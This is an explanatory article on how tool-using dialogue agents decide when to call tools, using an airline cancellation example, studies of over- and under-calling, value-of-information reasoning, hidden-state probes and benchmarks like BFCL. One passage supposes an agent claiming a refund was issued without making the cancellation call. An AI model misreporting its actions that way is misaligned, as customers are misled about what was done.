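# How dialogue agents learn when to call external tools, and the risks of letting them act

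## What a tool-using dialogue agent is and what it must decide

A tool-using dialogue agent is a program that converses with a person and can operate other software on that person's behalf. It is built around a large language model, a neural network that produces text one small piece, or token, at a time. Ordinary code connects the model to tools, which are outside programs such as a search engine, a calculator or an airline's booking system. Customer-service bots, coding assistants and chatbots that search the web are examples.

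Tools make up for two limits of a language model, which Lambert illustrates in *Basics of LLM Tool Use and The Road to Today’s Agents*, a lecture from a course on training language models. A model asked who is president today may get it wrong because its training data stop at some date, though a single search would fix that. A model asked to move papers from one folder to another can describe the move but can't carry it out, because it has no access to the disk. Tools remove both limits, but the agent must then decide when to use them. It will make things up if it never looks anything up, and it can do harm, such as cancelling the wrong flight, if it acts too readily.

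### One turn of the loop

Suppose an airline customer, already logged in, writes "cancel my Denver flight and refund me". The agent has two tools. `get_reservation` looks up the customer's bookings, and `cancel_reservation` cancels a booking and refunds the customer. This example is simplified from *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), which tests customer-service agents in a simulated airline with twelve tools.

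Along with the customer's message, the model receives a list of tool descriptions. Each one gives the tool's name, a plain-language account of what it does, and a schema, which is a machine-readable list of the arguments it takes. The description of the lookup tool might be:

```
{
  "name": "get_reservation",
  "description": "Look up a customer's reservations. Returns flights,
                  cabin class, booking time, insurance and status.",
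  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {"customer_id": {"type": "string"}},
    "required": ["customer_id"]
  }
}
```

Before calling a tool, the model knows only what the tool's schema tells it. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who use its Claude models, Claude receives the schema and later the result, but never the code that does the work. The schema's wording therefore matters a great deal. OpenAI's *Function calling*, the equivalent guide for its GPT models, suggests checking whether an intern could use the function correctly given only its description.

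Having read the message and the list, the model writes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and fills in its arguments:

```
{"name": "get_reservation", "arguments": {"customer_id": "C-4471"}}
```

At this point the call is only text, and nothing happens in the booking system until another program acts on it. That program is the harness, the software around the model that lists its tools, executes its calls and returns the results. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer et al., 2026) defines this type of agent as a language model plus a harness, which in its account also assembles the prompt and tracks the state of the task.

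The harness runs the lookup and appends the result to the conversation. Suppose the result shows that the customer has one Denver booking, number QX7R2M, in basic economy, bought three days ago with travel insurance, and that the flight is on schedule. The harness then runs the model again on the longer conversation. The model may write another call, which repeats the cycle, or a reply, which the harness passes to the customer. Lambert fits the loop into about a dozen lines of code. One message can lead to a single round or, in a coding agent, many rounds.

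Developers can make the harness enforce the form of a call. OpenAI, for example, offers a strict mode in which every call must match its schema. This is useful, but a call that matches its schema can still name the wrong booking.

### Calls that read and calls that write

An agent looks up a booking and cancels it through the same loop, but a mistaken cancellation does far more harm than a mistaken lookup. A read call only fetches information, while a write call changes something outside the conversation. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026), a benchmark of how well agents recognise their own limits, includes a checklist that classes getting the weather and searching documents as reads, and sending an email, buying stock and rebooting a server as writes. The checklist scores access to private data separately, which is sensible because `get_reservation` changes nothing but still returns a customer's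 travel plans.

The harness cannot always tell from a tool's name whether the tool only reads data or also changes it. In the Model Context Protocol (2026), an open standard for connecting models to outside systems, a tool's author can label it as read-only or destructive. As a precaution, an unlabeled tool is assumed to make destructive changes. But the specification treats every label as a hint, so a careless or dishonest author can mislabel a tool, and the label itself does not prevent the tool from doing damage.

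A system can also classify whole requests instead of single calls. The safety gate in *POLAR* (2026) first determines whether the customer's message needs only a text reply, lookups, or a change of state. The Denver message belongs in the last group, even though the agent's first call should be a lookup.

### Four choices, one customer

Airlines do not cancel and refund on request. Under the policy that Barres and colleagues give their agent, it may cancel a booking only if at least one of these holds:

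- the customer booked within the last 24 hours;
- the airline itself cancelled the flight;
- the ticket is business class;
- the customer has travel insurance that covers the reason for cancelling, which means health or weather.

Conditions like these, which the operator writes to limit what the agent may do, are called business rules. The cancellation tool does not check them and will cancel any booking it receives. The agent's policy contains an explicit warning about this.

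At each turn, the agent must decide whether to answer directly, call a tool, ask the user for information, or decline. This division comes from *When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025), a benchmark of when models should and should not call tools.

An agent should call a tool when the tool can provide the information or take the action that the request needs, and the agent has the arguments for the call. For example, if a customer hasn't given a booking number, the agent should look it up, even though a polite human clerk might ask for it. *PolicyGuide* (2026), a system that guides agents through company procedures, explicitly instructs the agent to look up any detail it can instead of asking the customer.

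The lookup result changes what the agent should do next. The ticket is basic economy and three days old, and the airline has not cancelled the flight, so the agent can cancel the booking only if the insurance covers the customer's reason. No database holds that reason, so the agent has to ask. It would also have to ask which booking the customer meant if the lookup had returned two Denver bookings. If the customer turns out to be ill, the agent must still list the details of the cancellation and get an explicit yes before it calls `cancel_reservation`, because the policy requires this for any write.

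If the customer's plans have simply changed, the agent should decline, and it may have to do so more than once. In a sample dialogue from *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025), a simulated customer with an uninsured basic-economy ticket is told the rule, says the matter is really important, and then asks for a partial refund, then for 10%, then for 10% or a voucher, all of which the agent should refuse.

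Declining covers two situations that are worth keeping apart. Here the agent has a tool that would do the job and may not use it. In *When2Call* the fourth option is narrower: the agent is unable to answer, because no tool it has fits the question. The airline policy treats the two differently as well. The agent denies requests that break the rules, and hands the customer to a human when the request lies outside what it can do. (The handover is itself a tool call, so the four categories leak a little.)

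The remaining option is to answer directly. If the customer asks how long a refund takes, the policy text in the model's context already contains the answer, five to seven business days, so a call would only add delay. The agent also answers directly after a successful cancellation, to tell the customer that it went through. Sending that message without having made the write call would be a serious failure, because the customer would believe that a refund had been issued when it hadn't. Ross and colleagues test for a related failure with questions that all need a tool, so any direct answer is made up.

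### Why the choice is hard

*Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) writes the choice as a function. At turn $t$ the agent is in a state $s_t = (h_t, \mathcal{T})$, where $h_t$ is everything that has happened so far and $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of available tools with their schemas. The agent's calling policy maps that state to a pair $(a_t, y_t)$, where $a_t$ is an action from the set {DIRECT, TOOL, ASK, UNABLE} and $y_t$ is the text that carries it out. This text is a structured call for TOOL and ordinary language for the other actions. The policy can be a trained network or a set of hand-written rules.

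The notation is simple, but the state does not announce the right action. For one thing, the model has to judge what it already knows. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*, another of the company's guides, describes the default: Claude calls a tool when the request matches the tool's description and the answer is not already in the conversation, and responds directly where the knowledge is stable. Nothing marks a fact as stable. A model may have read dozens of airlines' baggage rules in training, and it can recite an outdated one as fluently as the current one. (Whether a lookup is worth its delay and expense is a further question.)

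The agent must also judge whether a tool can do what the user asks. Irrelevant tools are fairly easy to rule out, as when someone asks an airline's agent for a recipe. Near misses are harder. Ross and colleagues give the example of a model that has access to a database of student records and is asked about the students' grades. In the Denver example, the customer might ask whether the inbound aircraft has left yet. `get_reservation` returns a status field, which sounds relevant but may not cover the aircraft.

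Missing information in a request causes a different kind of error. If a user asks "What's the weather?" without naming a place, Claude Opus, the larger of two models that Anthropic compares, will probably ask where. Claude Sonnet may fill in New York and continue. The harness can't catch this because New York is a valid value for the argument. A wrong guess is a nuisance in a weather lookup, but in a write call it could cancel a stranger's holiday booking. *PolicyGuide* therefore requires its agent to record the source of each argument in a write call, either a specific tool result or the user's message.

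Permission is probably the hardest of the four to judge. The rules are written in prose, while the facts they apply to are scattered across the booking record, the clock and the customer's account. Rules also interact. In the policy of Barres and colleagues, a customer may pay to change cabin even on a basic-economy ticket, and business-class bookings can always be cancelled before departure. Read literally, these rules let an uninsured customer whose plans have changed upgrade to business and then cancel. The policy doesn't settle whether the agent should allow this if the customer works it out, or whether it should suggest the idea itself, and two reasonable clerks might disagree.

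Researchers also differ on what counts as a wrong choice. Zhou and colleagues define a decision failure as calling a tool when one of the other three actions was right, or answering directly when a call was right. An agent that asks the customer for a booking number it could have looked up does not fail by that definition. The choice is also less exclusive in practice. The airline policy permits one call at a time and forbids replying in the same turn, but current commercial models can write several calls at once.

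### Rules, training and the mixture of the two

Programmers can write a calling policy, or the agent can learn one in training. In a rule-based design, programmers write code that decides or restricts which calls can happen. The airline's software might look up the booking whenever a customer picks "cancel" from a menu, and run the cancellation only if the record meets set conditions.

In a preference-trained design, the model learns its calling policy from judgements of which response is better. The policy is spread across the network's weights rather than written in code, so people find out when the model will look up a booking by watching what it does.

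Such a model is trained in several stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, which gives it its language and most of its general knowledge. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it to imitate example conversations, including well-formed tool calls. Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same conversation and shifts the model towards the better one. For a request with a missing detail, Ross and colleagues might pair a follow-up question with a tool call and mark the question as better. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training strengthens the behaviour that earns a reward, for instance for leaving the booking database in the correct final state.

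Lambert reports that preference tuning still works for tool use but has become less popular, and that the leading laboratories now focus on reinforcement learning. "Preference-trained" is therefore a slightly dated label for the newest models, since reinforcement learning shapes their behavior at least as much. They still belong in this group because their policy for calling tools is learned, not written by hand.

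The two designs have complementary strengths. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (Badhe, Shah and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a fixed workflow, which engineers can verify before anyone uses it but which cannot rearrange itself at run time, with tools that a model calls and combines as it goes. Most deployed systems need some of each, and the commercial interfaces are designed accordingly. By default, an OpenAI model decides whether to call a tool, but a developer can change a setting to require a call, force a particular one, forbid all calls or restrict the model to a subset of tools. OpenAI also advises developers not to have the model fill in arguments that the application already knows. In the Denver case, the harness could supply the customer's ID itself, so the model could not pull up another customer's booking by mistake.

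A stricter mixture uses code to check the model's calls before they reach the tool. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) translates an airline policy much like this one into code that refuses a booking without the user's confirmation. It also refuses a cancellation unless the agent has first looked up the reservation and one of the conditions for cancelling holds. The model can still attempt any call. But as written, the code accepts a confirmation from anywhere in the conversation and does not tie it to a particular reservation, so a customer's "yes" to an extra bag would also satisfy the confirmation check for cancelling the flight.

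## When a call is worth making, and whether models can tell

An agent can obey every business rule and still call tools badly. The airline's agent might search the web for a refund time that is already in its instructions, and find a page about a different airline. This is over-calling, which means calling a tool the model does not need. Under-calling means failing to call a tool it does need. Telling which has happened requires comparing the model's answers with and without the tool, but the agent has neither answer when it decides whether to call.

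### Need, utility and a limited number of calls

Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, make that comparison by running every request more than once. Let $s^{NT}(x)$ be the score, from 0 to 1, of the model's answer to request $x$ when it has no tool, and $s^{AT}(x)$ the score when the harness forces it to use one. They then define:

- **Need.** The model needs the tool on $x$ if $s^{NT}(x)$ falls below some threshold for an acceptable answer.
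- **Utility.** $\Delta(x) = s^{AT}(x) - s^{NT}(x)$, the change in score that the tool brings. This can be negative.
- **Affordability.** A call is worth paying for if the expected gain exceeds its cost. If the agent has at most $K$ calls to spend on a batch of requests, the best allocation gives them to the $K$ requests with the largest positive $\Delta(x)$.

Utility cannot exceed need, because a tool can only make up what the unaided answer lacks. No score goes above 1, so $\Delta(x) \le 1 - s^{NT}(x)$. A model that scores 0.95 by itself can gain at most 0.05 from a search, and could lose up to 0.95. High need does not guarantee high utility. A model that knows nothing about a subject has plenty of room to improve, but the search may return junk, or the model may misread good results.

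Need depends on the model and the request, but estimating utility also requires knowing about the tool and predicting its output, which does not exist yet when the model decides whether to call.

### What the models gained and lost

Wu and colleagues tested seven models, six with public weights and OpenAI's closed GPT-5.5, on three tasks for each of two tools. The tools were a calculator and a Google search that returned up to five titles and snippets. In the search tasks, the models described people, places and products taken from real chat logs, answered real users' questions, and answered short factual questions from an existing benchmark. In the calculator tasks, they solved word problems with very large numbers, multiplied chains of numbers, and squared numbers of up to 40 digits.

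In the first search task, called the entity task, the model writes a paragraph about one named thing for each of 500 prompts. Another model, GPT-4o, splits the paragraph into separate claims and checks each on the web. The score is the share of claims that are correct. The table gives the average scores. Percentages in brackets show how often the model searched, or how often it would have searched under a policy that compares the answers with and without search and keeps the better one.

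| Model | Never search | Always search | Model decides | Best in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.80 (56%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Qwen3-30B-IT | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.82 (95%) | 0.87 (60%) |
| Llama3.2-3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.83 (57%) |
| Mistral3.1-24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Gemma3-27B | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 (92%) | 0.85 (59%) |
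| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |

GPT-5.5 searched on about a third of the prompts and had the same average as if it had never searched. The hindsight policy searches only slightly more often and reaches 0.94, so the model's problem was mainly that it searched on the wrong prompts. Mistral never searched and lost 13 points as a result, while Llama searched on every prompt.

The hindsight column is an upper bound, as Wu and colleagues say, and for GPT-5.5 it is probably a loose one. They ran that model at a temperature that makes its answers vary from run to run. Keeping the better of two varying answers raises the average even if search doesn't help, so some of the gap between 0.85 and 0.94 is luck that no decision rule could reproduce.

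Wu and colleagues sort GPT-OSS-120B's scores into low (up to 0.1), middle, and high (0.9 and above), and count a low or middle unaided score as a need for search. By that measure, the model needed help on 350 of the 500 prompts. Forced search moved 154 of those answers (44%) into a higher band and left nearly all the rest in the same band. On the other 150 prompts, where the unaided score was already high, search moved 48 answers (32%) into a lower band. Over all 500 prompts, 58% of the answers stayed in the same band, although the middle band is so wide that some of their scores must have changed a good deal.

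One of the damaged answers was about "Sky Blue". Without search, GPT-OSS-120B described the colour, and every claim checked out. The search returned pages about Coventry City, an English football club nicknamed the Sky Blues, and about a women's team in New Jersey. The model wrote about those teams instead, and its score fell to 0.58. A person who wanted to know about the colour would have been worse off than the score suggests, because search had changed the subject as well as adding errors.

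Results on the other tasks depend heavily on the model. Forced search doubled GPT-OSS-120B's score on the short factual questions, from 0.38 to 0.76, but lowered GPT-5.5's from 0.65 to 0.57. Forcing Llama3.2-3B to use a calculator on the word problems corrected 10 wrong answers but turned 219 correct answers into wrong ones. Although the calculator never returns a wrong product, the model has to choose the right computation, write it in the required form and use the result in its answer, and a 3-billion-parameter model often fails at one of these steps.

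The search scores depend on GPT-4o's judgement. Three people checked 100 responses and agreed with almost all of its verdicts, but Wu and colleagues warn that such lopsided agreement is weak evidence of reliability. The calculator tasks don't have this problem, because a program checks the numerical answer.

### Mistakes in both directions

Models also misjudge whether they need help when asked directly. Wu and colleagues asked each model, without describing any tool, variants of the question such as "Do you know the answer?" and "Do you need help?", and the replies changed with the wording. GPT-5.5 sometimes searched after answering that it needed no help.

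Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, measured how often four small open models call a tool unnecessarily or fail to call one they need. They had each model attempt each question ten times without tools, and counted a tool as necessary for that model if it failed even once. Then they offered the model a calculator or a search tool and recorded whether it called it. The model's choice disagreed with its measured need on 26.5% to 54.0% of arithmetic problems, and on 30.8% to 41.8% of questions from TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions.

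The errors had no common direction. On arithmetic, Qwen3-8B made needless calls on 38.2% of problems and missed necessary ones on 3.5%. Llama-3.2-3B missed necessary calls on 39.0%. Qwen3-8B then switched sides on TruthfulQA, where it missed more calls than it wasted. A blanket instruction to call less, or more, would therefore help some models on some tasks and hurt others. (The test for need is strict. A model that gets nine attempts out of ten right counts as under-calling if it answers directly, even when that answer is correct, so the rates of under-calling are probably somewhat inflated.)

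Models also have trouble staying within a spending limit. Wu and colleagues gave them a pretend budget of $10,000 for the 500 entity prompts and varied the price of a search. Most models searched less as the price rose, but they still overspent. Gemma3-27B and Qwen3-30B-IT often broke the limit at prices above $50, where the budget covers fewer than 200 searches. When the prompt left out the number of remaining calls, and a model had to work it out from the price and the running total, none of them kept its searching under control.

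The harness can easily prevent too many calls by counting them and stopping at the limit, but getting models to use their calls on the right requests is harder. The comparison here is somewhat unfair to the models, because they received the prompts one at a time and only their first $K$ calls counted, while the ideal allocation was chosen from all 500 prompts at once.

### When to ask before acting

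Wu and colleagues' two tools only read or compute, and the difference between two answer scores does not measure the damage a bad write call can do.

A short expected-value calculation extends the account to write calls. The numbers in it are invented, to show how the quantities trade off. Let $p$ be the probability that the user wants this exact action, $H$ the harm if the agent takes it and the user does not want it, and $c$ the cost of a question, in the user's time and patience. Acting at once carries an expected harm of $(1-p)H$. Asking costs $c$ and, if the user understands the question and answers truthfully, removes that harm. So the agent should ask first when

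$$(1-p)H > c, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad p < 1 - \frac{c}{H}.$$

If $H = 20$ and $c = 0.1$ for the Denver flight, an unwanted cancellation is 200 times as bad as one extra question. The threshold is then $1 - 0.1/20 = 0.995$. An agent that is 99% sure should still ask, because the expected harm of cancelling without asking is 0.2, twice that of asking.

For looking up the booking, $H$ might be 0.02, the annoyance of a moment's delay. The expected harm can't reach 0.1 even if the customer certainly didn't want the lookup, so the agent should never ask permission for it. (Lookups that expose private data are another matter, and would need a larger $H$.)

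This is a small case of what decision theorists call the value of information, an idea that *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces to work by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply it to language-model agents. Their agent holds a belief $b$, a probability for each thing the user might want. Let $V(b)$ be the expected value of the best action under that belief, and $b_y$ the updated belief after answer $y$. The value of a question $q$ is

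$$\mathrm{VoI}(q) = \sum_y p(y \mid q, b)\, V(b_y) - V(b),$$

and the agent asks the question with the largest $\mathrm{VoI}(q) - c$, provided that it is positive. Otherwise it acts.

The general formula also covers a case that the short rule leaves out. Suppose a wanted cancellation is worth $B = 1$ and doing nothing is worth 0. Cancelling without asking then beats doing nothing only if $p$ is above about 0.952. Below that, an agent that can't ask should leave the booking alone, and asking is valuable because the customer might want the cancellation. That value is $pB$, which exceeds 0.1 when $p$ is above 0.1. With these numbers, the agent should ask whenever $p$ is between 0.1 and 0.995.

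A fixed confidence threshold, such as "ask if less than 90% sure", ignores $H$. Dong and colleagues compared their method with fixed thresholds in a guessing game where correctly identifying an animal earned 1 point and a correct medical diagnosis earned 10. With a penalty of 0.01 per question, their method scored 14.14, against 11.49 for the best fixed threshold. They also tested flight recommendations and online shopping. Across 20 combinations of task and question penalty, their method matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18. The researchers set the payoffs in these tests, but an airline using the method would have to assign its own value to an unwanted cancellation.

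The value of acting first also depends on whether the user can correct a mistake. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) counts a user's correction as information too, so its agent compares asking now with acting first and then acting again after the user objects. If the airline could restore a cancelled booking within the hour, $H$ might fall from 20 to 1 and the threshold from 0.995 to 0.9.

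The weak point is the estimate of $p$. To use a threshold of 0.995, an agent has to tell 99% from 99.9%. Suppose it puts $p$ at 0.998 in cases where customers want the action 97% of the time. It will skip the question, and the expected harm will be 0.6, six times the penalty for asking. Models whose reports about their own knowledge change with the wording of the question are unlikely to be that precise about a customer's wishes. This is a good reason for the airline policy to require an explicit yes before any write. The agent will ask some unnecessary questions, but it won't have to estimate $p$.

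A high $p$ does not mean the agent is allowed to act, either. The uninsured customer whose plans have changed almost certainly wants the refund, but the agent should still decline.

### When2Tool

Reads leave more room for judgement, and Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, built a benchmark for exactly that judgement. Unlike the When2Call benchmark of Ross and colleagues, When2Tool always supplies a suitable tool and varies whether the model needs it. It has 18 simulated environments, covering three kinds of need:

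- **The computation may be too large.** An easy task is 20 + 20. A hard one multiplies two numbers in the billions or trillions.
- **The model may not know the fact.** An easy task asks for the year of the first Moon landing. A hard one asks when the Accord of Velmorath was signed, a treaty that Sun and colleagues made up and that exists only in the tool's database.
- **The procedure may be too long to follow without a slip.** An easy task asks what `print(2+3)` outputs. A hard one asks for the result of a program that loops 20 times.

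Sun and colleagues checked the easy, medium and hard levels by testing six open models, four Qwen3 and two Llama, without tools. On average, the models solved 69.4% of easy tasks, 54.4% of medium tasks and 15.5% of hard ones.

When the models had tools but no advice about using them, they called them often. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks, although it can solve about three quarters of them unaided. Sun and colleagues also cite the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, which made 864 calls on the same tasks. That is weaker evidence of over-calling, because tasks that are easy for most models are often hard for this one. It solves only 37% of them without help, so it needed many of those calls.

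The obvious remedy is to tell the model to call less. Sun and colleagues tried several prompts. "Only if necessary" changed almost nothing, saving 0.06 calls per task on average. A prompt that described tools as expensive and to be used sparingly had more effect:

| Task level | Calls saved per task | Accuracy lost (points) | Points lost per saved call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.55 | 6.3 | 11.3 |
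| Medium | 0.47 | 7.9 | 16.9 |
| Hard | 0.35 | 11.1 | 31.5 |

Each dropped call lowered accuracy almost three times as much on hard tasks as on easy ones. This is because an agent that drops a call gives up its utility, as Wu and colleagues define it, which is usually close to zero on an easy task, where the model would have been right anyway, but close to the whole score on a hard one. Ideally, a model warned about expense would drop calls on easy tasks and keep them on hard ones. The models did cut more calls on easy tasks, but they were not nearly selective enough. Llama-3.3-70B was an exception, and its accuracy rose by 1.1 points under the sparing prompt.

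Another remedy is to have the model reason about whether it needs a tool before it acts. With this step, some Qwen models could make fewer calls on easy tasks with less loss of accuracy, but they still lost a lot on hard ones. The Llama models did much worse. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2% because it said it would call a tool and then never wrote a valid call. This looks more like a formatting problem than poor judgement about when to use a tool.

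### Reading need from inside the network

Sun and colleagues then looked for the missing judgement inside the network. As a language model processes a prompt, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. A linear probe is a classifier that multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability.

To build the probe, they had each model attempt 900 training tasks without tools, and labelled a task as needing a tool if the model failed. They recorded the hidden states from all layers at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Then they fitted the probe to predict the label from these states, and tested it on 2,250 new tasks.

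The standard measure of such a classifier is the AUROC, which here is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen task that needs the tool higher than a randomly chosen one that doesn't. Guessing yields 0.5 and perfect ranking yields 1. The probes reached 0.89 to 0.96 across the six models. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.93, even though it could barely produce a call when it had to reason first. Only 90 labelled tasks were enough for an AUROC above 0.81 on every model.

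Probe and Prefill is a method for putting this signal to work. It has three steps:

1. The harness runs the prompt through the model, which it must do anyway, and reads off the hidden states.
2. The probe computes the probability that the model needs the tool, and the harness compares it with a threshold.
3. The harness writes the opening sentence of the model's reply. Below the threshold this is "I can solve this directly without using a tool." Above it, the sentence is "I need to use a tool for this question." The model continues from there.

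The probe adds less than a millisecond. Raising the threshold saves more calls but loses more accuracy, so an operator can choose how much accuracy to give up for fewer calls, which a handful of prompts does not allow. The model can still ignore the opening sentence and do the opposite.

With the threshold at 0.5, the method reduced calls by 38% on average and accuracy by 1.7 percentage points. The best prompt at comparable accuracy reduced calls by 4.2%. On hard tasks, accuracy fell by 3.4 points for each call avoided, about a ninth of the drop under the sparing prompt.

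Results varied widely around the average. The four Qwen models ranged from a gain of 0.1 points to a loss of 4.0. Llama-3.3-70B gained 5.2 points, while Llama-3.1-8B lost 9.8, in part because it often did not follow the opening sentence. Sun and colleagues got better results on that model with a stricter version, which commits the model to either a tool call or a final answer by writing the first characters. At a lower threshold, this version reduced the model's calls by a fifth and its accuracy by 1.6 points. Anyone adopting the method would have to test it on their own model first.

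Reading the model's hidden state with a probe also worked better than asking the model. On Qwen3-4B, Sun and colleagues kept the opening sentences but chose between them by asking the model whether it could solve the task unaided. At about 0.76 calls per task, accuracy was 87.1%, against 90.4% with the probe. Fine-tuning the same model on 6,000 examples of when to call and when to answer left its number of calls roughly unchanged. This was only one training setup, though, and reinforcement learning can reward making fewer calls more directly.

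### Need is easier to predict than utility

Wu and colleagues trained estimators of their own on the six open models, using small neural networks and only the last layer's hidden state. One predicts need and another predicts whether the tool will improve the answer. Averaging their AUROC figures over the six models gives:

| Search task | Predicting need | Predicting positive utility |
|---|---|---|
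| Entity descriptions | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Real user questions | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Short factual questions | 0.73 | 0.71 |

These figures are much lower than When2Tool's, even for need. The difference in layers may explain some of the gap, but the choice of tasks probably matters more. Sun and colleagues designed theirs to be clearly easy or clearly hard, whereas real users ask about whatever they like.

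On average, utility was harder to predict than need. The gap was clear for the entity descriptions but slight for the short factual questions, probably because search usually found the answer when the model didn't know it, so need and utility nearly coincided. Giving the utility estimator a description of the tool did not reliably help. A description of a web search tool doesn't show what a search for "Sky Blue" will return.

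The need estimator helped some models more than others. When searches were limited to 40% of the entity prompts, letting the estimator choose which prompts got a search raised Gemma3-27B's score from 0.67 to 0.71 and Mistral3.1-24B's from 0.70 to 0.75. For GPT-OSS-120B, it made no difference at that limit and did slightly worse than the model's own choices at 20%.

Mistral's results also show what can go wrong when need is used as a proxy for utility. When Mistral chose whether to use the calculator, it did so on 5% of the word problems and scored 0.51. When the need estimator chose, it sent 43% of the problems to the calculator, and the score fell to 0.43. The estimator may well have picked out problems that were hard for Mistral, but Mistral uses the calculator badly. It scored only 0.28 when it had to use the calculator on every problem, so it did better when it rarely used it.

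### Does the model already know?

The title of Sun and colleagues' paper says that agents already know when to call tools. A successful probe supports only the narrower claim that a classifier trained on hundreds of labelled outcomes can predict, from the model's internal activations, whether the model will fail without a tool. That result has several possible explanations.

The probe may be picking up how hard a task looks. Hard tasks in When2Tool contain twelve-digit numbers, invented names and long programs, so a classifier that saw only the text might also do fairly well. Sun and colleagues partly tested this by training a second probe only to separate easy tasks from hard ones. At about 0.46 calls per task, it gave 82.2% accuracy, against 84.8% for the original, so labels based on the model's own failures add something. They acknowledge that this doesn't rule out surface cues.

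Tests on unfamiliar material support the same conclusion. Applied without retraining to six sets of open-domain questions, the When2Tool probes had AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.80, well above chance but well below their scores on the benchmark's own tasks. Sun and colleagues also trained probes on only three of the five environments in each category. These worked about as well as the original probes, but the test included the three training environments. Cheng and colleagues, whose questions were less neatly graded, could detect the need for a tool fairly well for arithmetic and noticeably less well for TruthfulQA.

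A network can also contain information that doesn't affect what it does. Cheng and colleagues trained one probe to predict whether a tool was needed and another to predict whether the model would call one. In the late layers, just before the model starts its reply, the two probes relied on nearly perpendicular directions, so moving a hidden state along one hardly changes the reading on the other. In most of the mismatches, the first probe's prediction of need was correct but the model did the opposite. The researchers call this a gap between knowing and doing.

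That name assumes the probe's reading is the model's belief. The same data also fit a more modest description, in which the network computes features that go along with difficulty but training never connected them firmly to the decision to call. Researchers can test whether a signal drives behaviour by interfering with it. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) did this with a different signal, one related to harmful requests. It lined up with the calling decision in all seven models they studied, but removing it changed calls on new requests by more than a random control in only four of them.

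Probe and Prefill does not settle whether models can tell when a call is worth making, because the harness decides whether to call and the model continues from a sentence the harness supplied. This may not matter much to an operator who can read the model's hidden states, since a predictor of failure that takes little compute is useful whether or not it counts as knowledge. Customers of a closed model such as GPT-5.5 generally can't read those states, and Wu and colleagues trained no estimators for that model.

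The tools in these experiments compute things or look them up, so it was natural to predict whether the model needed them. That prediction is of little use for the Denver cancellation, because no model can cancel a flight without the booking system. The agent has to find out whether the customer wants the cancellation and whether the airline allows it. A probe can't read the customer's reason for cancelling from the hidden state before the customer has given one.

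## How tool use is measured

An agent that can write to a database may cancel the wrong flight and still send the customer a flawless message. Benchmarks for such agents therefore have to evaluate the calls as well as the answers. Broader benchmarks also check how the calls changed the database and what steps the agent took.

### Single calls

The narrowest tests give a model one request and a list of tools, and a program compares the model's call with a reference call. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) has become the standard benchmark of this type.

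The leaderboard's checker parses each call into an abstract syntax tree, a structure with separate slots for the function's name and each of its arguments. This prevents a stray space from making a correct call fail, as it would if the checker compared raw text. According to *LoopTool* (2025), a call must name the right function and include every required argument with the correct type and value. In the Denver example, `get_reservation` with the ID C-4471 would pass, and the same call with another customer's ID would fail. The method scales easily to thousands of functions because the checker doesn't have to run them.

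*Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (2026) describes basic tasks that vary in the number of tools available and the number of calls required. In a "simple" task, the model has one tool and needs one call, so the task mostly tests whether it supplies the right arguments. A "multiple" task adds other tools to choose from, and a "parallel" task needs several calls, such as one call to a music player for each artist the user names. No call in these categories depends on the result of another, unlike in the Denver cancellation, where the agent gets the booking number from the lookup.

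The leaderboard also tests whether a model refrains from calling a tool when none of those offered fits the request. Version 4 has 1,124 such tests among its 5,106 samples, according to EvalScope's guide to running the benchmark, *bfcl v4*. *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026) describes a model that was asked to "Find out about traffic laws in Texas" and called a related but unsuitable tool, `lawsuit_search`. Three models, each fine-tuned on a different set of synthetic examples, made errors of this kind on 17, 11 and 6 of 240 tests.

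A model passes these tests if it writes no call at all. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) warns that a model that fails to respond can therefore score well. So can a model that makes up a Texas traffic law, because the checker does not assess the reply. (The When2Call benchmark does separate a made-up answer from a question or an admission that no tool fits.)

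According to its project page, Gorilla's *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* added multi-turn conversations in version 3, and its version 4 additions include web search and memory. In the multi-turn tasks, the checker examines both the model's response and the state of the simulated system, such as a file system, after every turn. A model that fails one turn fails the whole task. In 2025, Patil and colleagues found that the best models excelled at single-turn calls but still had trouble with memory and long sequences of decisions.

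### Settings the user never mentions

A correct call can fail because of something elsewhere in the system. Lu, Holleis and colleagues (2024) tested this in *ToolSandbox* with 1,032 scenarios and 34 tools, many of them for operating a simulated phone. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to send a text message while cellular service is off. The agent has to ask for the missing details, look up the contact, try to send the message, read the connection error, turn the service on and try again. In a harder version, the phone is in low-battery mode, and the agent has to turn that mode off before it can turn on cellular service.

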